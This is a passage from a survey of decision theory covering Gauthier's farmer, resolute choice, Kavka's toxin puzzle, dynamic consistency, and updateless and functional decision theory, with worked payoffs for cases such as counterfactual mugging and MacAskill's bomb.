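David Gauthier reached a similar view by thinking about cooperation between people. *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994) adapts a story from Hume. A farmer's crops will be ready next week, and his neighbour's a week later. The neighbour will help him only if she expects help in return. But the farmer is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, and he doesn't care about her either way, so once he has had her help, returning it would only leave him worse off. Suppose that help is worth 10 to whoever receives it and leaves whoever gives it worse off by 4.

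The farmer is a poor liar and his neighbour is a good judge of sincerity. Gauthier argues as follows:

1. Receiving help and returning it is worth 6 to the farmer. Harvesting alone is worth 0.
2. To get help, he must sincerely assure her that he will return it. He can't do that unless he intends to return it and believes that he will.
3. If he thinks he will have better reason not to help her, and that he will act rationally, he can't believe this.
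4. He must therefore treat the fact that helping her belongs to the best course of action he can choose as the stronger reason.

Giving a sincere assurance and then breaking it would be worth 10. The farmer could do each of these things, but he can't choose them together, because an assurance he plans to break isn't sincere.

Gauthier considers the objection that the weight of a reason can change, so that the assurance binds the farmer this week but not in a fortnight. He answers that a farmer who foresees the change can't give the assurance now. He also rejects the excuse that harvesting alone is the best a rational person can do, because being rational affects which possible act a person chooses but doesn't make the others impossible.

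### The resolute buyer

In the two-day sale, a resolute buyer compares complete plans on Monday. He can buy box 1, buy box 2, refuse everything, or pay $0.20 to cancel the offer. Refusing everything leaves him $0.20 better off than paying to cancel, wherever the money is, so he doesn't pay and avoids the sure loss. Oesterheld and Conitzer use the name policy-CDT for a version of CDT that evaluates whole plans this way.

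CDT, however, ranks a plan to buy a box above the plan to refuse everything. The seller filled the boxes on Sunday, so the buyer can't influence their contents on Monday, and by CDT's calculation at least one of the plans to buy a box is worth $0.50 or more. He buys a box as planned and loses $0.25 on average, which is 5 cents worse than paying on Monday. If the seller's predictions were perfect, the box he bought would always be empty and he would lose the whole dollar.

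The agent does better if he makes his plan before Sunday, because the plan can then influence the prediction. CDT therefore assigns an expected value of −$0.25 to a plan to buy a box and $0 to a plan to buy nothing.

| Buyer | On Monday | On Tuesday | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT, sophisticated | pays | gets no offer | −$0.20 |
| CDT, myopic | refuses | buys a box | −$0.25 |
| CDT, resolute, plans on Monday | refuses | buys a box | −$0.25 |
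| CDT, resolute, plans before Sunday | refuses | buys nothing | $0 |
| EDT | refuses | buys nothing | $0 |

Policy-CDT therefore needs a rule about when the plan begins. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider having the agent follow the plan it would have committed to, using CDT, just before its first decision. Suppose the agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint. On Friday a predictor scans its brain, and on Saturday it faces Newcomb's problem. A commitment to one box made before Thursday's decision would have influenced the scan, so under policy-CDT the agent takes one box on Saturday. Without the peppermint decision, its first decision would come after the scan, and it would take both boxes. A defender of CDT will find it hard to accept that a decision about a peppermint changes how many boxes the agent should take. By the same rule, offering the buyer a peppermint on Saturday would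 protect him from the seller completely.

The rule is also hard to apply when another person makes one of the choices. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine that the buyer's wife makes the Monday decision. They share a bank account, hold the same beliefs and both follow CDT, so she pays the $0.20. The couple loses the same amount as the buyer did alone, but it is unclear whether policy-CDT should count her choice as part of his plan.

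### Binding and willpower

Resolve helps EDT more. An EDT agent that plans to look at Wells's light and then take the box for free, and follows that plan, pays no fee and averages $1,000. A homeowner can likewise resolve to refuse every blackmail letter, but only before one arrives. If she first learns of the scheme from the letter, she has no earlier plan to carry out.

In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) distinguishes two ways an agent might bind itself. It might have an extra option, such as signing a contract, that leads directly to the outcome of following a certain plan. Or it might have the willpower to do whatever it has planned. Meacham argues that willpower makes no difference to an agent that always follows standard decision theory. If its plan agrees with the theory at every step, it would have acted that way anyway. If the plan conflicts with the theory at some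 step, an agent that carries it out no longer follows the theory. So resolute choice replaces the recommendations of CDT or EDT at the later steps, rather than helping an agent stick to them.

The difference matters even when nobody is making predictions. In a case Meacham takes from Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, Satan offers Eve half an apple, then a quarter, then an eighth, and so on, with infinitely many pieces offered within two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her, but if she accepts infinitely many, she is expelled from Eden and loses 10. Accepting any one piece doesn't affect how many of the others she takes, so CDT and EDT both tell her to accept every piece, and she ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. A resolute Eve could plan to take the first hundred pieces and stop. She would then have to refuse the next piece, even though taking it would make her slightly better off whatever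 she did about the rest.

Arntzenius and his coauthors excuse a theory when it leads to disaster only for agents who can't bind themselves. Meacham shows that this excuse would favour EDT. An EDT agent that could bind itself would do well in the transparent Newcomb problem and in the bets on the Yankees. Binding wouldn't help a CDT agent if the predictor had made its forecast before the agent was born, because the agent would still choose both boxes. Meacham himself rejects the excuse. He thinks it has problems similar to those of earlier attempts to excuse a theory by appealing to mixed acts.

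### Drinking the toxin

Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle shows the step that critics of resolute choice find hardest to accept. A billionaire with a reliable brain scanner offers an agent $1,000,000 if, at midnight, it intends to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin causes a day of sickness but no lasting harm. Only the intention counts, so the agent keeps the money even if it doesn't drink. Suppose the agent would pay $1,000 to avoid the sickness.

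By the afternoon, the agent either has the million or doesn't, and drinking costs it $1,000 in both cases, so a sophisticated agent foresees that it won't drink. It can't intend to do what it is sure it won't do, so it gets nothing unless it can pay for a device that forces it to drink. McClennen used a version of the puzzle to show the advantage of resolve. A resolute agent doesn't need the device. It forms the intention, collects the million, drinks the toxin and ends up $999,000 ahead.

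Gauthier's reasoning supports this. Intending to drink and then not drinking would be worth $1,000 more, but the agent can't choose the two together. *Practical Rationality and Preference*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, reports Derek Parfit's objection to Gauthier that acting on a disposition isn't always rational, even if it was rational to form it. The agent had excellent reason to become someone who would drink, but that reason no longer applies in the afternoon. Defenders of CDT make the same distinction about one-boxing in Newcomb's problem.

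A critic who accepts this distinction still can't advise the agent to collect the money without drinking, because an agent that knows in advance it will accept that advice can't form the intention to drink. The dispute is more about what to call the act of drinking than about which kind of agent gets paid. Whether an opponent can exploit the agent depends only on what the agent will do.

Resolve is harder to defend when a plan has already failed. Gauthier notes that a farmer who returns his neighbour's help is still better off than if he had harvested alone, and the toxin drinker is also better off than if it had never planned to drink. Now suppose that a sincere threat has a 95% chance of winning $1,000 and costs nothing if it works, but costs $4,000 to carry out if it doesn't. Making the threat is worth

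0.95 × $1,000 − 0.05 × $4,000 = $750

If the threat fails, carrying it out leaves the agent $4,000 worse off than if it had never made the threat. But an agent that knows it would back down can't make the threat sincerely, and so gives up the $750. Gauthier admits that he can't fully reconcile an agent's reasons with its aim. He concludes that because people deliberate from different points in time, they can't always expect acting on their reasons to make their lives go as well as possible.

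### Planning an act in order to justify it

If an earlier plan gives an agent a reason to act, the agent seems able to create reasons just by making plans. Suppose a red box is worth 10, a blue box is worth 8, and planning an act adds 3 to its value. Planning to take blue raises its value to 11, which is enough to justify taking it over red. With a large enough bonus, an agent could justify any act by planning it first. Michael Bratman and John Broome have both raised this objection, known as bootstrapping.

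On Gauthier's account, planning an action doesn't by itself add a reason to do it. An agent has reason to carry out a plan only if the plan is part of the best course of action the agent could have chosen. A plan to take red was available and better, so planning to take blue gives the agent no reason to take blue. This answer works as long as the ranking of plans doesn't depend on what the agent expects to do. But if a nearly infallible predictor has already filled the boxes, an agent following CDT can rank taking blue first if it is confident that it will take blue, and resolute choice then keeps it from correcting a poor plan later.

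Richard Holton replies that a resolution doesn't add to the reasons for an act, but can make it reasonable not to reconsider whether to do it. The woman who has resolved to exercise every day can reasonably exercise today without considering whether today's session is worthwhile. If she does reconsider, the resolution gives her no extra reason to exercise. This avoids bootstrapping, because blue is still worth only 8 to anyone who compares the boxes. But it also makes resolve more fragile, because a seller can get the buyer to reconsider just by giving him something new to think about.

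Bratman (2016) accepts that there are practical reasons to be an agent who plans, but thinks they don't fully explain why a plan should guide someone in a particular case. He adds that sticking to plans is connected to governing oneself over time, which supports "a modest plan conservatism".

These replies apply only to plans the agent really adopted. Someone who buys a box on Tuesday can say that he had planned to, and his behaviour may not show whether he did, because a myopic buyer and a resolute buyer who planned on Monday both refuse to pay and then buy a box. A statement made before the choice would be better evidence, if it was specific enough to rule out some of the options. Gauthier allows people to change their minds when the situation turns out to be different from what they expected, or when their values change, so the agent should also name in advance the conditions for dropping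 the plan, rather than be free to invent them afterwards. The claim to have had a plan is also more credible if the agent has already given something up for it, or has kept to similar plans when they turned out badly.

### When the power to plan makes an agent poorer

Schwarz adds a coin to Newcomb Insurance to show exactly how the power to bind its later choices can leave an agent worse off. Before betting on the prediction, the agent can now take one box, take both, or let a fair coin decide. The predictor foresees its choice infallibly, but can't foresee how the coin will land. These are the expected payoffs:

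| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| Take one box, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Take both boxes, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Take both boxes, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |
| Toss the coin, bet "right" | $75 | −$25 |
| Toss the coin, bet "wrong" | $125 | $25 |

An agent that chooses a whole plan can settle only on tossing the coin and betting "wrong". Any other plan looks worse than some alternative once the agent expects to follow it. If it tosses the coin, the two predictions are equally likely, so it averages $75. An agent that picks the best self-supporting act at each step still takes one box, bets "right" and gets $125.

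If the opaque box is full, both agents can expect $125. If it is empty, the planner can expect $25, while the agent that chooses step by step would lose $75. But the box is always full for the step-by-step agent, and only half the time for the planner. Schwarz concludes that the agent shouldn't bind itself to the earlier plan here, even if it can.

He uses the case to separate several principles that people might have in mind when they ask for dynamic consistency:

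- **If an agent could rationally choose a plan as a whole, it can carry out the plan by rational choices at each step.** The coin case refutes this for the form of CDT that requires the best self-supporting act.
- **If a plan has the highest expected value, each of its steps still does after the earlier ones.** Schwarz thinks CDT should reject this, because a plan can rank first only while the agent expects not to follow it. Taking both boxes and betting "wrong" is worth $175 to an agent sure of taking one box. Once it has taken both, it expects that bet to lose $25.
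- **If a plan is permissible at the start, the rest of it remains permissible as the agent carries it out.** Schwarz proves this for the form of CDT that permits any self-supporting act, but gives a counterexample for the form that requires the best one.
- **If a plan ranks first given that the agent will follow it, so does each of its steps.** Schwarz can prove this only with extra assumptions, one of which is that the agent is never unsure what it would choose later.

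Gallow answered with his example of exchanging boxes, in which a plan to keep the first box is permissible before the agent picks it but not afterward. Schwarz agreed that the plan does not seem to stay permissible if the predictor can foresee the first pick.

### Agreement between earlier and later selves

Under another repair, a CDT agent values later acts in advance just as it will value them at the time. In Spencer's choice between two rooms, taking a box is then worth $50 to the agent from the start, so the agent enters the second room instead of taking $35, as his Guaranteed Principle requires. The repair isn't enough to satisfy that principle in every case, and it doesn't make the agent richer in this one. With the credences from Spencer's less extreme example, an agent that enters the room and takes a box can expect to leave with $26, $9 less than the $35 it turned down.

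Huttegger and Rothfus (2021), in *Bradley Conditionals and Dynamic Choice*, find that EDT can also make earlier plans and later choices agree, but only on some definitions of a plan. They call an agent dynamically consistent if, whenever it accepts a plan at the start, it still accepts the rest of the plan at every later choice the plan leads to. EDT fails this standard if a plan is just the claim that one of its possible endings will come about. For example, planning to look at Wells's light and then buy the box amounts to saying "I will buy with the light on or buy with the light off", which is bad news because it makes buying with the light off more likely.

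Huttegger and Rothfus get better results by treating a plan as a set of conditionals, such as "if the light is on, I buy, and if it is off, I buy". Suppose that, on this treatment, the agent gives each setting of the light a weight of 1/2 under either plan. Assessed in advance, buying is then worth −$333 and taking the box for free is worth −$667. The agent therefore agrees with its later self and has no reason to pay the $2,000 fee. It looks, buys the box and loses $2,000 on average, whereas the agent that paid the fee lost $1,000. Like the resolute buyer who planned on Monday, it no longer pays to restrain its later self because it has adopted that self's opinion.

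In his 2020 dissertation, summarised in his *Academic CV*, Gerard Rothfus tries to prevent the conflict from arising. His principle of Autonomy requires a rational agent to regard its acts as evidence only of what they cause. He proves that CDT agents who satisfy this principle are dynamically consistent, and gives a method for turning violations of it into inconsistencies. CDT and EDT also agree for such agents.

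Autonomy makes the agent consistent, but others can still predict his choices. If the buyer in the two-day sale regards his purchase as no evidence about the boxes, he values buying at $0.50 on both days and refuses to pay on Monday. If the seller is right 75% of the time, the buyer still loses $0.25 on average. To defend his belief, he would have to ignore the seller's record or find a reason it doesn't apply to him.

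Switching to a new theory may not remove the inconsistency either. Critics use certain assumptions about agents' beliefs to show that CDT and EDT are dynamically inconsistent. In *Evidence, causality, and sequential choice* (2024), Rothfus finds that under the same assumptions, every decision theory that satisfies two attractive postulates has a similar problem. Anyone who accepts this result must give up a postulate, reject the assumptions, or allow that a rational agent may abandon its own best plan.

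In *Against dynamic consistency*, DiGiovanni is willing to allow the last of these, based on Hedden's time-slice view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* points out that inconsistency may be unavoidable for someone with no lasting concerns, but is puzzling in someone who keeps the same concerns and serves them badly. The buyer's concern stays the same, since he wants money on both days. Even if rationality doesn't require his choices to be consistent with each other, as Huttegger and Rothfus note, he may have practical reasons to avoid a predictable loss.

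## Updateless and functional decision theory

A resolute agent can only carry out a plan it has already adopted. If the homeowner first learns of the XOR Blackmail scheme from the letter, she has no plan, so resoluteness gives her no reason to refuse to pay. Under updateless decision theory (UDT), she should follow the plan that would have been best to adopt beforehand, even if she never made one.

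Wei Dai first described the theory in a forum post of August 2009, according to *Timeline of decision theory*. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, presents it as a procedure:

1. Fix a prior, which is the agent's set of credences before it observes anything.
2. List the policies. A policy f assigns an act to every observation the agent might make.
3. Value each policy by EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E). Here E is a complete course of events, U(E) is its value to the agent, and M(f, E) is the prior probability of E if the agent follows f.
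4. On observing X, do what the highest-valued policy says to do after X.

The calculation in the third step doesn't use X. The agent uses an observation to determine which part of the policy applies, but never to rank the policies.

### Counterfactual mugging

The standard test of UDT comes from *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009). An honest and reliable predictor tells an agent that it tossed a fair coin, which landed tails, and asks the agent for $100. Had the coin landed heads, the predictor would have given the agent $10,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would hand over the $100 after tails. The two will never meet again.

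| | Heads | Tails | Average before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Refuse if asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

A UDT agent pays, because paying is the better policy under the prior. CDT and EDT agents refuse, because the coin has already landed and paying now costs $100 for certain. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* notes that both would have seen the value of agreeing if asked before the toss.

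Someone who knew about the game in advance could sign a contract that fined her $1,000 for refusing to pay. Nesov rules this out by having the agent learn of the game only after the coin toss. A resolute agent is then in the same position as the homeowner with the letter, and keeps its $100.

A symmetric version of the problem makes the payment look less like a lost gamble. The predictor asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if the agent would have paid after the other result. An agent that pays in both cases always gains $9,900, and one that always refuses gets nothing. CDT still refuses, because the present payment doesn't cause the $10,000. EDT may pay, since paying after heads is good evidence that one would have paid after tails.

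### One ranking for every moment

UDT usually agrees with ordinary updating. Let P(x) be the prior probability of observing x, and let W(f, x) be the average payoff of policy f after that observation. Then

EU(f) = Σ P(x) × W(f, x)

In most problems, P(x) is the same for every policy, and W(f, x) depends only on the act that f assigns to x. The agent can then maximise the sum by choosing the best act for each observation separately, as an agent that updates does. But in counterfactual mugging, the payoff after heads depends on the act the policy assigns to tails. An agent that updates on tails considers only the −$100 and ignores the effect on the payoff after heads.

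An agent's earlier and later selves conflict when they rank the same plans differently. A UDT agent uses one ranking throughout, so its later self has no reason to abandon the best policy, and its earlier self has no reason to pay to restrict later choices. It also has no reason to pay to avoid free information, as long as nobody reacts to its looking, because it can always choose a policy that ignores the information.

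In XOR Blackmail, a policy of refusing costs less on average than a policy of paying, so a UDT homeowner refuses even after receiving the letter. In the two-day version of Adversarial Offer, the best policy is to refuse both offers, so a UDT buyer keeps his money.

The buyer's policy ranks first only if the seller's prediction varies with it. If the buyer treated the contents of the boxes as fixed, he would buy a box, as the resolute CDT buyer did. UDT therefore needs both an early prior and a rule for calculating M(f, E) that specifies what else would be different if the agent followed another policy.

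Choosing a whole policy also prevents some self-fulfilling forecasts. Suppose a predictor tosses a coin, shows the agent the result and offers three buttons. Button C pays $3. Buttons A and B each pay $4 if the predictor thinks the agent would have pressed the same button after the other result, and nothing otherwise. If an agent sees heads and expects that it would have pressed C after tails, it values A and B at $0 and presses C. It would reason the same way after tails, so its forecast is correct and it gets $3. A UDT agent compares policies and finds that "always A" and "always B" are worth $4 each. It breaks the tie once, before looking at the coin, so it presses the same button in both cases.

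### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares propose functional decision theory (FDT), which treats a decision as the output of a mathematical function that takes the agent's beliefs and goals as inputs. The agent evaluates each option by asking what would follow if the function gave that option as its output.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and a good predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the world. Neither calculator affects the other, but both give 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048 because both depend on the same piece of arithmetic. They call this subjunctive dependence. A predictor that models the agent accurately depends in the same way on the agent's decision function. If both calculators happen to be pink, their colors have no such connection, because painting one green wouldn't change the other.

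In their notation, the two theories maximise

CDT: E(payoff | do(act = a), x)

FDT: E(payoff | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

where P is the agent's probability distribution, G is a graph of what depends on what, and x is the observation. CDT intervenes on the physical act and updates on x. FDT intervenes on the function's output for the input x, and doesn't otherwise update on x. The formula sets one output at a time, but Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version that chooses whole policies, as UDT does.

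An FDT agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem, because changing the function's output would change the prediction. It also pets the kitten in the parasite case, because the parasite doesn't model anyone's decisions and would be there whatever the function's output. An EDT agent also takes one box but doesn't pet the kitten, while a CDT agent pets the kitten but takes both boxes.

FDT does better than CDT and EDT in a case from Derek Parfit. A driver finds a man dying in the desert and will take him to the city only if she believes he will pay her $1,000 on arrival. She detects lies with 99% accuracy, and being left behind would be equivalent to losing $1,000,000 for him. Once he is in the city, FDT tells him to pay, while CDT and EDT tell him to keep his money. If he knows he will keep it, he can't honestly promise to pay, and he expects to lose 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. A man who would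 pay expects to lose only 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990.

FDT's response to blackmail depends on the blackmailer's accuracy. Suppose she can start a program that will publish a secret, costing her and her victim $1,000,000 each, unless the victim sends her $1,000. She starts it only if she predicts that the victim will pay. If she mistakes a refuser for a payer 0.09% of the time, refusing costs $900 on average and paying costs $1,000, so an FDT agent refuses. It refuses even when the program is already running and it knows that she has made a mistake. At an error rate of 0.11%, refusing would cost $1,100 on average, and the agent would pay.

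### Supposing that a function had a different output

A mathematical function can't have a different output from the one it has, so an agent using FDT has to suppose something impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they can't define such logical counterfactuals. Their formula takes the graph G as given, and they describe inferring G from observation as perhaps the theory's largest open problem.

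Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) raises three difficulties for FDT. First, mathematicians accept that anything follows from a false mathematical supposition. If it is false that FDT takes two boxes, the agent could conclude that the opaque box would be both full and empty if it did, much like the agent in the five-and-ten problem. Second, if an agent supposes something that contradicts the axioms of arithmetic while staying certain of those axioms, its probabilities are no longer coherent. Third, FDT's output for one problem may be connected with its outputs for others. If the agent can't hold those other outputs fixed, it might choose an act because of what a different act would achieve in a different problem.

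Logical inductors partly address the second difficulty, because they can assign sensible probabilities before computing everything their beliefs imply. But they supply conditional probabilities, which are closer to what EDT uses than to what FDT needs.

Schwarz asks why the agent shouldn't suppose something possible instead, such as "I am the kind of agent who takes one box." Yudkowsky and Soares consider a similar proposal, in which the agent imagines using a different decision function. They object that the predictor has modelled the function the agent really uses. To get the right answer, the agent must imagine the predictor treating that function as if it behaved like the new one, which brings back the impossible supposition.

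Another approach is to build the graph like a causal graph. Researchers can often identify causes among several events by checking which events become independent once others are known. An agent that is still uncertain about some mathematical facts could run the same check on them. If it already knows the facts, it would first have to return to a state of uncertainty about them, perhaps by rewinding a logical inductor. Alternatively, it could count two facts as connected when a proof of one would help it prove the other.

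The agent must also decide how to treat observations that depend on its choice. This problem doesn't arise with physical causes, because nobody has yet observed the effects of an act she is still considering. But the man from the desert can see that he is in the city, and he is there because the driver predicted that he would pay. FDT recommends paying only if he sets that observation aside when he imagines refusing. These ideas narrow down what a definition would have to do, but someone applying them still has to draw much of the graph by intuition.

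MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, thinks there is no fact about whether a predictor is running the agent's algorithm, because only our interpretation settles the matter. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one does not. The two calculators run the same algorithm if the sign means "positive" abroad, but different algorithms if it means "negative" there.

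MacAskill also points out that a predictor needn't run anything like the agent's algorithm. If Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, the predictor could ask only where people come from. FDT would presumably treat this as a mere correlation and take both boxes. MacAskill finds it implausible that a small difference in how the predictor works could change FDT's recommendation. Any theory that maximises expected value switches suddenly when one option overtakes another. The greater worry is that nobody can say where FDT's switch occurs.

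*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) sharpens the objection with two predictors that always agree. One checks for a gene that nearly always goes with taking both boxes, and the other simulates the agent. Whichever predictor is used puts $3,000 in the first box if it expects the agent to take only that box, and the second box holds $1,000. FDT takes both boxes if the gene test determines the contents and one box if the simulation does. The post argues that it is absurd to choose differently when the predictions are always the same. A defender of FDT could answer that CDT makes a similar distinction, since it treats a payment that an act causes differently from one that depends on a gene that always matches the act.

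The post also considers replacing the impossible supposition with ordinary evidence, so that the agent asks how well it would expect to do if it learned that its algorithm gives a particular output. This has a clear meaning, but it turns FDT into an updateless form of EDT, which would leave the kitten alone. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) argues that one-boxing must be right once we assume that the agent and the predictor depend on the same decision procedure. This settles the problem as stated, but a real agent has to find out whether the assumption is true.

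Suppose the seller in Adversarial Offer predicts her customers' choices from their handwriting and is still right 75% of the time. If FDT treats the link between choice and prediction as a mere correlation, an FDT buyer holds the contents of the boxes fixed, calculates as a CDT buyer does, and loses $0.25 on average. An updateless EDT buyer declines the offer because he counts every correlation that holds under his prior.

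### The bomb

MacAskill's best-known objection applies even if someone defines logical counterfactuals. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The right one is empty and costs $100 to take. The left one is free but contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent and put the bomb there because it predicted that the agent would take the right box. If it had predicted that the agent would take the left box, it would have put no bomb there. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases, and the agent is the last person in the universe, so nobody will learn anything from the choice.

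FDT recommends the left box. A policy of taking it costs nothing unless the predictor errs, while a policy of taking the right box costs $100 almost every time. If L is the loss from burning to death, in dollars, the left box is better when

L / 10²⁴ < 100

which holds for any L below 10²⁶. MacAskill objects that the agent can see the bomb. He proposes a principle, Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent that is certain what each act will bring should choose the act with the best result. FDT violates it here, and UDT violates it whenever it pays the counterfactual mugger.

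Demski replies to MacAskill that taking the left box is best under the probabilities that define the problem. He thinks anyone who states a decision problem should be able to say how agents come to face it, and that we should judge agents by how they do across the whole process. By this standard, the agent with the bomb resembles a gambler who has lost a bet at excellent odds. Unlike a gambler who can no longer withdraw his stake, however, the agent can still save its life by paying $100.

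Another commenter noticed that the story leaves out what the simulated agent sees. If that agent sees an empty left box, the best policy is to take the left box when it is empty and the right box when the left one holds a bomb, so UDT recommends the same choice as MacAskill. His objection works only if the predictor simulates an agent that sees a bomb. Even then, UDT's recommendation to burn assumes that the agent cares how its policy does in cases other than its own, and someone who cares only about what happens to her from now on has no such reason to burn.

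*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) suggests that the two sides are answering different questions. Everyone agrees that committing in advance can be beneficial, so the post recommends making one general commitment now, to do whatever it would have been good to commit to beforehand, even in situations one hasn't foreseen. Someone who keeps this commitment acts as FDT requires, but can admit that taking the left box is irrational when considered by itself. This is close to resolute choice, except that the plan covers every situation. The commitment can't justify taking the left box to someone who never made it, and the post leaves open whether anyone could keep it when facing a real bomb.

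MacAskill prefers to apply CDT separately to acts and to characters. In a prisoner's dilemma, confessing may be the right act even though the right kind of person to be is one who stays silent. This explains the appeal of FDT without changing the advice about acts, but it gives the agent two different verdicts on a single choice.

### Who does better?

Yudkowsky and Soares defend FDT mainly by its results. Schwarz replies that who does better depends on whom one counts. Among people whom a blackmailer is threatening with ruin unless they pay $1, those who pay do much better. People disposed to refuse do better only if the count includes everyone the blackmailer left alone. He thinks a decision theory should give good results across a wide range of decision problems, however the agent came to face them.

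He adds that a CDT agent can also discourage blackmail if it is proud enough to prefer mutual ruin to paying. Such pride changes what the agent wants rather than how it decides, and it would make refusing rational under CDT. It wouldn't help a homeowner or a buyer who wants only money.

Schwarz also describes a case in which FDT seems to make people miserable. A woman knows that having a child would ruin her life, but her father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT. Suppose she values a happy life at 10, a miserable one at 2 and never having existed at 0, and is 90% sure that her father followed FDT. If FDT recommends not having children, she has only a 10% chance of existing, so that output has an expected value of 1. If it recommends having them, she exists but is miserable, for a value of 2. FDT therefore recommends having a child, although she already exists and could have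 a happy life without one.

Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in "fair" problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behaviour. They concede that they have no exact definition of fairness. For example, someone could punish anybody who acts as a copy of a particular FDT agent does. The outcome would then depend only on behaviour, but that FDT agent would be guaranteed to lose. Schwarz notes that defenders of CDT won't accept Newcomb's problem as fair either, since the outcome also depends on a box whose contents the agent can't control.

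### Which prior?

The woman in Schwarz's case would choose differently if she started from a prior that already included her own existence. UDT's advice often depends on such choices. In counterfactual mugging, let h be the prior probability of heads. Paying is the better policy if

10,000h > 100(1 − h)

which means that h must be above 1/101, or about 1%. An agent that wants to keep its $100 can therefore claim afterwards that it had always thought heads very unlikely.

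A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* imagined a second predictor, "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay the first. If p is the prior probability of meeting No-mega instead of the first predictor, paying is worth $4,950 × (1 − p) and refusing is worth $10,000 × p. UDT then pays only if p is below about 0.33, and it doesn't update p after meeting the first predictor. Others replied that a predictor who rewards people who pay is just as easy to imagine, so the two might cancel out. Whether they do also depends on the prior.

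By Pearce's lemma, a policy is best, or tied for best, under some prior unless another policy or mixture of policies does better in every possible world the agent considers. If those worlds include predictors that reward strange behaviour, very few policies are ruled out. Someone who could choose both the worlds and their probabilities after acting could therefore justify almost any behaviour.

The agent loses this freedom if it has to state its prior first and use it for every decision. An agent that assigns heads a probability of 0.5% to avoid paying the mugger must also accept a bet that wins $1 on tails and loses $100 on heads. Few people could write down a prior to use for every decision, and those who could would be reconstructing it from their current beliefs.

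MacAskill worries that an agent that relies on its prior would ignore what it learns. Suppose someone is 70% sure they prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, then tastes both and prefers hummus. Demski answers that "eat whichever I turn out to like" is also a policy. If the preferred sandwich is worth 1 and the other 0, this policy has an expected value of 1 under the prior, compared with 0.7 for always eating avocado, so UDT follows it and chooses the hummus.

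It is harder to say how much mathematics the prior should include. Suppose the mugger uses a distant digit of π instead of a coin, and asks for money because the digit is odd. An agent whose prior treats the digit as unknown gives odd and even equal chances, and pays. An agent that could calculate the digit from the start has no reason to pay, because it never thought the digit might be even. Nesov's version raises the same question, since he stipulates that the coin was always bound to land tails. An agent with a more ignorant prior accepts more of these bargains, but it also relies on the judgement of a self that knew less.

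A prior that is too trusting leaves a UDT agent open to fraud. Suppose a share c of the people who play this game are honest and the rest always claim that the coin landed tails. Paying is then worth

4,950c − 100(1 − c) = 5,050c − 100

which is positive if c is above about 2%. If the agent thinks that 5% are honest and in fact none are, it loses $100 every time. The fraud can also promise a larger prize at no cost, because the promise concerns a coin toss that the agent has already lost. If the agent's prior matches the true frequencies, it gains on average from paying, although it still hands over $100 for nothing whenever the coin really lands tails.

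### Racing to commit

Refusing blackmail works because the blackmailer decides whether to make a threat by predicting how the victim will respond. If she makes threats whatever she predicts, and always carries them out, refusing costs $1,000,000 every time and paying costs $1,000, so FDT pays. She therefore has a reason to become someone who ignores predictions, and her victims have a reason to become people who refuse even then, so that she gains nothing by it. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026) argues that decision theory turns into game theory whenever predictors consider what someone would do in situations that may never arise. On this view, the seemingly irrational refusal to pay is a familiar strategy for deterring threats. The paper also sketches a version of FDT meant to avoid the theory's problems of definition.

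Two agents that can predict each other may both try to commit first. Suppose they have to divide $10, and each can be firm or flexible. Two flexible agents get $5 each. A firm agent gets $8 from a flexible one, which keeps $2. Two firm agents get nothing. If r is an agent's prior credence that the other is flexible, being firm is worth 8r and being flexible is worth 5r + 2(1 − r) = 2 + 3r. Being firm is better when r is above 0.4.

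If both start with r = 0.5, both are firm and neither gets anything. An agent that updated would see that the other was firm and settle for $2. A UDT agent may refuse the $2, because a policy of giving way to firm opponents would have encouraged the other to be firm. Each would also like to choose its policy before learning what the other has done, which means committing while it knows less. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* advises people to make the general commitment as soon as possible. That is sound advice against a predictor with a fixed rule, but two agents that follow it can still both be firm and lose the whole $10.
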